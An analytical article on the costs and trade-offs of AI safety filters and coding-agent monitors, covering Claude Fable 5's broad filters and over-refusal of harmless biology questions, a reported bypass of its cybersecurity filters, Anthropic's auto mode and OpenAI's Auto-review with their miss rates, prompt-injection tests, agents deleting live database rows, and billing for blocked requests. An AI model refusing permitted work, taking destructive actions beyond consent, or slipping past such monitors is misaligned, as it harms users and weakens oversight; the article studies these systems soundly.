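Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the new system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% counted conversations, each of which may contain many queries, and it came from a different filter guarding a different model. Compared with the researchers' own version of the older type of filter, which refused 0.073% of queries, the new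 system reduced refusals by about a third. The two designs in between refused slightly less than the final one. The last step seems to have greatly reduced the computing needed and produced the best results in security testing, while adding a few more refusals.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic rolled out the cheaper system in early 2026.

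With computing this cheap, wrong blocks can easily cost more than running the filter. If answering a request costs the company a hypothetical 1 cent, a million requests cost $10,000, and a filter with 1% overhead adds $100. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter blocks 500 of those requests. If all 500 are harmless, the lost business exceeds the filter's computing cost once the average wrong block costs the company more than 20 cents. With the 2025 figures, the filter's computing would have cost $2,370 and the break-even cost per wrong block would have been 62 cents. A programmer on a large contract who gives up on a model after a bad refusal would cost the company far more than either break-even amount.

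### Broad filters for an earlier launch

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, shows how a company may choose to bear that expense. It was the most capable model Anthropic had offered to the general public. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, and differs mainly in its filters. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

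Anthropic knowingly set these filters to block many harmless requests. Most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained at launch that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later added in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

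Anthropic's wish to launch early made its filters stricter here, although competition can also make filters laxer. A broad filter is quick to build because it can block nearly all of biology without distinguishing a vaccine researcher from a weapons maker, while a precise one takes experts weeks. Anthropic in effect gave up some usefulness to biologists so that it could sell to programmers and everybody else sooner. It also had a safety reason, since a broad filter is less likely to miss something dangerous, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

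The fallback made this choice cheaper. A user whose request is blocked still gets an answer from a capable model, so, billing aside, the company probably loses less business per block than it would with a flat refusal. But customers who choose Fable are paying for abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a biologist who paid those prices would have received answers mostly from Opus 4.8.

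Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of requests blocked could be much lower. If every session contained 20 requests and 5% of sessions had one blocked, the filters would be blocking only 0.25% of requests. January's 0.05% was a share of requests, so comparing it with the 5% doesn't establish that blocking rose a hundredfold. The filters had certainly become broader, but the size of the change can't be calculated from these two figures.

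Outside testers saw more fallbacks, as expected from tests with many science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The same model could plausibly have a fallback rate below 5% overall and a refusal rate near 100% on those questions, because most people never ask about either subject.

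A broad filter can also make a model look weaker, even to buyers who would never trigger it, because buyers compare models by their test scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published scores that blended Fable and Opus 4.8.

The 1% overhead may not apply to Fable either. Anthropic stated it for the narrower filters of January 2026 on a different model, and covering cybersecurity and most of biology would tend to raise *p*. The figure also excludes labour. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity filters in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. Business customers also had to accept that Anthropic would begin keeping all their traffic on these models for 30 days, partly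 to find new kinds of misuse and partly to reduce false positives.

### July and August: more blocking, then less

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with an additional classifier.

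Anthropic says the new classifier stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. These false positives disrupt more work than those from a virology filter, which affects only a few specialists, because debugging is a large part of what programmers use the model for. When Anthropic made a previously hidden safeguard visible in June, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives from it too.

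It is doubtful that the July classifier prevented much harm. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. If so, blocking Fable from identifying them did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic has an interest in making the lapse look minor, but outsiders could repeat the comparison, since most of the models tested were publicly available. The classifier did help Anthropic get its product back on the market. The government's order had suddenly made a dangerous request that got past the filter very expensive for the company, regardless of the harm to anyone else, and a stricter filter was the natural response.

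Anthropic describes requests as lying on a range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. It sets the filter's cut-off on the harmless side of the point where real danger begins, so that small classifier errors don't let dangerous requests through. It calls the gap between the two points a safety margin. The filter blocks requests in this gap even though they are probably innocent. For Fable, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin requires no extra classifier computing or research, but users whose requests fall within it don't get Fable's answers.

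Narrowing the margin safely takes more effort. For the biology filter update announced on 7 August, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

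Such a large cut within two months suggests that the filter had been blocking mostly harmless questions. Anthropic had said so at the launch, but the cut gives a rough idea of the scale. The figure does not measure false negatives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both harmless and harmful uses, but it could still miss slightly more of them than the old one did.

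The remaining blocks mainly affect professionals. After the update, Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The update therefore helped the many people with an occasional medical question more than the few for whom the filter mattered most. Anthropic tells customers in *Claude Fable 5.2* that many cybersecurity and biology queries to the successor model still go to less capable models.

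### The November 2026 pause

In June, Anthropic launched a model with filters that it considered too broad and improved them afterwards. In November, it instead paused general releases until it develops better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The pause applies to new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so it does not affect access to Fable 5.2.

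WORLD's wording suggests that Anthropic is more worried about what its filters miss than about what they wrongly block. If false positives were the only problem, the company could have launched with a very wide safety margin, as it did in June. Perhaps it no longer thinks a wide margin is enough protection for its next models. It may also have found that customers tolerate broad filters less than it had hoped, although the evidence for that is weaker.

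While the pause lasts, a new model earns nothing from the general public until the filter is ready. If such a model would bring in an extra $500 million a month (again an invented figure), finishing the filter a month early is worth $500 million, far more than the difference between a 1% and a 2% overhead. This gives Anthropic a strong incentive to improve filters quickly. It also gives the company an incentive to declare them good enough, and because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

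In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Investors don't seem to have expected the pause to cost much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The shares had been trading only since 19 November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic announced its separate training delay on the same day as the pause, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the pause on releases in particular.

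## Automated checks on the actions of coding agents

The permission prompt is the simplest check on a coding agent. The agent stops, shows the proposed command, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A prompt needs almost no computing, but it takes up the customer's time and delays the work they are paying for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's original settings required approval for every file edit and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that answers most of these prompts for the user.

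### Why users stop reading the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. High approval does not prove carelessness. If one prompt in a hundred asks for something objectionable, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of them. But users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do push back on some questions. (Rejecting a plan may just mean preferring another approach.)

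Surveys by university researchers give better evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the risks is probably not the main cause. The sample wasn't representative, though, and the difference may arise because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

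In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering.

Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that weak human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Anyone who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves everything inside the script.

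Many users therefore turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks bypassed, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much.

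*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one employee's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

The prompts therefore hurt the companies in two ways. Users who leave them on get less work out of the agent, and users who turn them off are more likely to have an accident that they may blame on the product. Anthropic also has a direct interest in long sessions, because customers use far more of its product when an agent works through the night than when it waits for a click.

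Customers wanted a replacement too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building one before Anthropic released its own. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Anthropic chose this example for its marketing, but the fact that an engineer spent time building a replacement is fairly good evidence of demand.

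### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs review. The user's own rules settle some cases, and file reads and most edits inside the project folder are exempt. The user can inspect and undo such edits with version control, the software that records changes to a project. These exemptions reduce computation and waiting time. Anthropic suspends very broad permission rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier.

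Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, go to the quick yes-or-no check. Anthropic instructs this check to err on the side of blocking. Its answer is a single token, so nearly all of the cost comes from processing the input.

If that check flags the action, the same model reasons about it before deciding. This slower check takes almost all of its input from the cache, but the reasoning is new output, which incurs the full cost.

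Both checks use the same written rules. The classifier must judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. The default rules list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs, searching for passwords the user never mentioned and sending internal data to outsiders.

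A separate probe scans the web pages and files that the agent reads. It looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material to take control of the agent. If the probe finds any, it warns the agent. The classifier never reads this material, so the hidden instructions can't influence it directly.

In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default and let users choose another model. On some connections, Anthropic's servers now check actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests. Claude Code blocks an action if the server returns no verdict on it.

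### Fewer wrong blocks, more misses

Anthropic's March results show how the slower check changed the errors. The figures below restate its percentages as counts.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Real dangerous actions missed, out of 52 | 3 or 4 | about 9 |
| Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 18 | 57 |

The slower check examines only what the quick check has flagged. It can clear a flagged action but can't catch one that the quick check let through, so adding it can never reduce the number of misses. The size of the increase is uncertain, because with nine misses among 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Misses roughly tripled in the larger set of simulated leaks, which suggests that the increase in the smaller sample was not due to chance.

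The slower check adds to the computing needed, but much less than if it ran on every action. Suppose that a quick check uses 1 unit of computing and a slower one uses 10, because the model has to write out its reasoning. (Both numbers are invented.) If 8.5% of actions go on to the slower check, the average rises from 1 unit per action to 1.85, compared with 10 if the model reasoned about every action.

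Anthropic added the slower check to reduce wrong blocks, even though the quick check alone used less computing and missed less. Friction must therefore have shaped the design as well as computing use. The two are hard to separate completely, because an agent that retries after a wrong block also uses computing. In the invented example, the slower check would save more computing than it used if each retry took more than about 10 units.

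Without the slower check, auto mode would also have kept interrupting people, because it hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. If 8.5% of reviewed actions were wrongly blocked, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. At the higher rate, an agent working overnight could stop before finishing its job.

The loss in safety depends on how often agents attempt dangerous actions. If one in every 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, then for every 10,000 reviewed, the slower check would let through about one more dangerous action and prevent about 810 wrong blocks. That seems a good trade if the dangerous action deletes a scratch file, but a bad one if it deletes a company's customer records.

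Anthropic made a similar choice about what the classifier reads. A version that read only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic added the users' messages. Also including the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made detection worse, so the company left those out.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The stricter rule in the November documentation requires the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the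 particular branch that the agent will overwrite.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode in April on tasks designed so that the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed most of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked far more harmless ones than in Anthropic's tests. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode exempts from review, so the exemptions that save time and computing also reduce detection. The study attributes the gap between its miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

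### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent can read files, edit files in permitted folders and run commands within fixed limits. Only requests to go beyond those limits reach Auto-review.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users for all 720 actions, 240 times as often as the reviewer did in this snapshot. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how restrictive the user has made the sandbox.

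The sandbox in effect does the job of auto mode's quick check without using any tokens, so OpenAI can use a slower review for the remaining 7%. In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on its low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so OpenAI could presumably have improved detection by paying for a stronger reviewer.

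In a test on actions that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. It may have been right to reject some of the other 0.9%, because users approve nearly everything, including some actions they shouldn't.

In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional attacks it missed not serious enough to block.

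These rates are higher than the 83% that auto mode caught among its 52 real cases, but they don't show that Auto-review is the better monitor, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise. Auto mode itself caught 94% of simulated data leaks.

The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI gives its reviewer a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic withholds the messages and results from its classifier, which did worse in the company's tests when it could read them. That result may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewer, which is a different model with different instructions.

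OpenAI has published the code of Auto-review, so outsiders can check how it works. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that a separate session reassesses the exact action Codex is about to take. If that session takes too long or returns an unreadable answer, the action does not run. Both companies have therefore chosen to accept some needless blocks when the monitor fails.

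Auto-review can't catch harm that the agent does inside the sandbox, such as damage to files it has permission to edit. Users who widen the sandbox to avoid delays also reduce the number of actions that are reviewed. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company warns that auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, and extended the default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan by late November. It justified the change mainly with the experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%.

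According to Anthropic, the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but didn't know which behaviour the research vendor was measuring. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. If these testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, they would therefore have caught about 5% of its misses (6 of 116).

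Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. Even early in a session, they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Low stakes may have contributed, or the testers may not have understood the commands. The prompts, which Anthropic designed, may also have been poor. The study compares auto mode with only one way of asking for approval, and a product with fewer and clearer prompts might have done better.

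Another limit is that every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the test hardly measured auto mode's known weakness, which is misjudging consent. The 89% figure also excludes wrongly blocked actions, though the March results suggest these are rare in ordinary work. The testers stood in for people clicking through prompts, so their results are weak evidence about an engineer carefully checking changes to a live database.

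Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, and it designed the comparison and published the figures itself. Still, the gap is so large that moderate flaws in the design could hardly reverse it. A separate experiment by Yan, as summarised by Salerno and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The case that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval is fairly strong. The case that it is safer than careful approval is much weaker, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

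### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work. But people had chosen their own settings, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

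Anthropic hired two outside firms to attack auto mode. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's project, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so the changes probably did more than fix the examples Anthropic had seen.

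Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running Auto-review. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of the resistance must have come from the models themselves, leaving auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review made a much bigger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

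The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted to see more independent confirmation. That seems reasonable. Hiring an outside firm makes it harder for a company to fool itself, but the company still decides which tests to pay for and which results to publish.

### Claims about productivity

Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The longer stretches are a direct result of removing prompts. The 25% figure is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been Anthropic's most productive users. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

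Independent research covers coding agents in general rather than auto mode. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and others, which linked the adoption of Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub to a lasting rise in the number of pull requests developers merged. They also cite a study by Becker and others, in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers who believed they were working faster. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to what they gain from fewer prompts.

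Customers' reports have a similar weakness. At Gusto, a business software company, auto mode had blocked at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, even if the agent never attempts anything dangerous. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many blocks were useful.

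Some customers in Anthropic's own marketing still make certain decisions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each of the agent's actions when it works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

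## Who is billed for checks and for blocked requests

An agent running overnight in auto mode may trigger hundreds of checks. Whether the customer pays for them depends on the plan, how the customer connects to the model, and the software version. Blocked requests have separate billing rules, which Anthropic changed in June 2026 and again in September.

### The charge for auto mode's checks

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it warned that the mode might have "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". The company gave no figure, but its prices allow a rough estimate. Suppose the classifier reviews 200 commands in one long session, and the transcript it reads grows steadily to 40,000 tokens. The average check then reads 20,000 tokens, for a total of 4 million. The default classifier, Claude Sonnet 5, costs $2 per million input tokens, and according to Anthropic's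 *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), cached input on most models costs a tenth of the usual price. If nearly all the text comes from the cache, the checks cost about 80 cents, plus 10 cents to store it there. Without caching, they would cost $8.

Ninety cents is probably a small part of what such a session costs, because the agent also reads the results of its commands and writes far more than the classifier does. But if 500 programmers at a company each ran two such sessions a day for 250 working days a year, the checks would cost about $225,000 annually.

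On 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, Anthropic stopped charging customers on those plans for the checks. The timing makes commercial sense, because people who had never chosen auto mode would otherwise have found it using up their allowance. Anthropic also planned to make auto mode the default for enterprise, API and cloud customers "in the coming month", and to stop charging them for the checks too.

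Anthropic has since extended the default to those customers but has only partly removed the charge. According to its documentation from 24 November, about eleven weeks after the month ended, Anthropic still counted classifier calls towards token usage on Enterprise plans, API accounts, and accounts with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

A large exception applies when Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests. Claude Code then makes no separate classifier calls, so Anthropic doesn't bill for any. Enterprise and API customers working in a terminal need a recent version of Claude Code for this, and Anthropic is still rolling it out gradually on direct connections. A company could therefore be billed for one programmer's checks but not for the same checks run by another.

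Server review also fails on some connections. Many companies send their AI traffic through a gateway, a program that can log or filter it on the way out. If the gateway strips out the request for a review, or the result, Claude Code goes back to making its own classifier calls, and the company may have to pay for them. The same happens on cloud platforms and in regions that don't have server review yet. Once Claude Code has switched to its own calls for the rest of the session, it shows a notice about the charges to customers who have to pay them.

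Server review may not be entirely free either. Anthropic says there are "no separate classifier calls to count", which leaves open whether the main request carries extra tokens. A setting controls server review, so customers could test this by running the same tasks with it on and off and comparing the token counts. They would need many runs, because an agent rarely does the same task exactly the same way twice.

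Customers can also choose which model does the checking when Claude Code makes its own calls. In recent versions, the CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL setting replaces Sonnet 5 with another model, though Claude Code ignores the setting in some situations and logs the reason. Sonnet 5.5 has the same basic input price as Sonnet 5, but in October Anthropic halved Sonnet 5.5's price for cached input to 10 cents per million tokens. Using Sonnet 5.5 would cut the cost of checks in the example from about 90 cents to about 50, if both models count tokens the same way.

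The bill can also rise without anyone intending it. If a company's policy rules out Sonnet 5, Claude Code uses the session's main model for the checks, or an Opus model if the main model is Fable. On Claude Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens, the same 200 checks would cost $2.25.

### OpenAI's free reviewer

OpenAI instead divides its customers by how they sign in. Its October 2026 help page, *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, says Auto-review's checks are "free and don't count toward your plan's usage limits" for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. On a plain reading, this includes employees of companies that pay OpenAI by the token, since they also sign in with ChatGPT accounts.

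That answers one of the questions in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, where a customer asked whether thousands of review turns counted against paid usage. The other user who replied did not know either. Their confusion is understandable, because the dashboard shows free reviews alongside the models that use up the allowance.

People who connect Codex through an API key probably pay for reviews, because OpenAI charges them for the tokens Codex uses and its promise of free reviews covers only ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's earlier warning that automatic review can add to Codex usage may apply to them, or it may be out of date.

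OpenAI can afford this generosity more easily than Anthropic can, because Codex's sandbox lets most actions run without review, whereas auto mode sends most shell commands to its classifier. Both companies count any extra work the agent does after a refusal as ordinary use.

### When a filter blocks a request

In September 2025, Anthropic billed customers for any output up to the point of refusal. On 2 June 2026, it stopped charging API customers for requests that a filter blocked before the model wrote anything. Fable 5 came out a week later, with filters that blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. Without the change, customers would have paid Anthropic's highest public prices for many refusals.

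Under the rules Anthropic published that month, these blocked requests did not count against a customer's rate limits either. (A rate limit caps how much a customer can send in a given period.)

The waiver never covered answers that a filter interrupts partway through. Anthropic charges the normal price for the input and for the output already written. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a customer sends 20,000 tokens and the filter stops the answer after 3,000 tokens, the customer owes 20 cents for the input and 15 cents for the unfinished answer.

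How the customer receives the unfinished answer determines whether it is useful. With streaming, text arrives as the model writes it. If the customer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, that text stays in place and the replacement model continues from it. Without streaming, Anthropic leaves the partial text out of the response and the replacement model starts again, so the customer pays for 3,000 tokens that nobody reads, though the usage record lists them.

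### Moving a long conversation to another model

Switching models has a hidden cost because each model needs its own cache. Suppose a conversation with Fable 5 has reached 100,000 tokens. While it stays with Fable, each new message reuses the stored text at a tenth of the input price (a fortieth on Fable 5.1). If a filter sends the conversation to Opus 4.8, that model has to process all 100,000 tokens and store the result again.

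Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. The switch would therefore cost the same as 125,000 or 200,000 ordinary input tokens. At Opus 4.8's input price of $5 per million tokens, that is about 63 cents or $1, not including output charges.

For the launch of Fable 5, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained Anthropic's discount for this situation, called a fallback credit. Anthropic bills the replacement model's input as though it were already in the cache. The 100,000 tokens then cost the same as 10,000 ordinary ones, or 5 cents, which is what the customer would have paid if the whole conversation had been with Opus.

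The credit covers only text that was in the cache when the filter blocked the request. If someone opens a conversation by pasting in a long report and the filter blocks that first message, nothing has been cached yet, so Opus 4.8 processes the report at the full input price.

The credit also doesn't cover switching back to the original model. Anthropic may keep the conversation on the replacement model for about an hour, and by then the original model's cache will often have expired. Storing 100,000 tokens again on Fable 5.1 would cost $1.25 at the five-minute rate, 25 times as much as the discounted switch to the replacement model. A researcher whose work mixes harmless questions with questions that trigger the filter could pay this several times a day.

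### Who has to claim the credit

Most customers only need to set up a fallback to get the credit. Anthropic applies it automatically when its servers retry the request, and the fallback feature in its software development kits does the same. Customers using Anthropic's own apps don't see any of these steps.

Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the credit, and Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes how. The developer adds a special header to the original request. If a filter blocks that request, the response includes a credit token, a string of characters that works like a voucher. The developer then has five minutes to send the same conversation, with the token, to an approved replacement model.

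The retried prompt must match the blocked one exactly, and even a difference in the headers can invalidate the voucher. Developers often delete the old model's reasoning before an ordinary retry to save tokens, but doing so here loses the discount.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, are more likely to have to deal with this, because Anthropic's servers don't retry requests there. These customers need either the developer kit or their own code to retry them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, imposes the same five-minute limit and accepts a voucher only on the platform that issued it.

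Anthropic doesn't offer the credit for requests sent in batches or for those blocked on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work. A Haiku customer who switches models therefore pays full price to store the conversation again. The sums are small, but they may still matter to Haiku customers, who tend to care a lot about price.

### Charging for some blocks again

On 24 September, Anthropic resumed billing for requests that a filter blocks before any output if they concern dangerous biology, ask for help developing competing AI models, or try to extract the model's internal reasoning. Requests blocked for cyberattacks and other kinds of harm remain free. All blocked requests again count against the customer's rate limits.

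Anthropic says the purpose is to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards "at scale", which is plausible. Under the June rules, somebody could test a filter with thousands of slightly different requests and pay only for those that got through. Now 10,000 blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200 on Fable 5.1. A serious attacker could easily afford that, and one using a stolen account wouldn't care. A rival sending millions of requests to copy the model's reasoning would notice the cost more. The rate limits may well be the greater obstacle, since they slow down even attackers with plenty of money.

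Anthropic chose these three categories because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. Charging only where a blocked request is likely to be a real violation is sensible, but a low volume of false positives can still be a large share of the blocked requests. Suppose a biology filter blocks 200 of every million requests, and 150 of those are harmless. Wrong blocks would affect only 0.015% of all requests, but three-quarters of the blocked requests billed to users would be harmless.

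According to Anthropic's description of its biology filter, Fable still passed professional questions about virology and toxicology to another model after the August update. This suggests that the people most likely to pay for wrongly blocked requests are those whose work the update helped least.

The table gives the input costs when a filter on Fable 5.1 blocks a 100,000-token conversation before any output and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It excludes the cost of the new message and the answer.

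| State of the conversation | Blocked for cybersecurity | Blocked for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Cached, credit applied | 5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Cached, credit missed, new five-minute cache | 62.5 cents | 65 cents |
| Never cached | 50 cents | $1.50 |

The September change makes little difference to a customer in the middle of a conversation, because Fable 5.1's cached input is so cheap. The change triples the input cost for a customer who sends a long document without caching, such as a biologist who asks Fable to summarise a batch of long papers.

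A faulty program that keeps resending a blocked request can increase a company's bill, because the same model will usually block it again. If the program retried an uncached 100,000-token biology request 50 times, the blocks would cost $50 on Fable 5.1. They would have been free in July. The company might not notice for a while, because Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring tools that look for errors will miss it.

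Anthropic says the list of billed categories may change as it keeps measuring false positives. It earns nothing from blocking a request in a category with many false positives, so it has a modest financial reason to make its filters more precise. But because Anthropic does the measuring, it could also decide that a category's existing error rate is low enough and start charging for it.

### Filters sold as separate products

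Developers can also get filters that don't come with a particular model. OpenAI has long offered a free moderation endpoint, a service that sorts text and images into categories such as violence and self-harm. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Model Armor are priced by how much text they check, and developers can use them with models from several companies.

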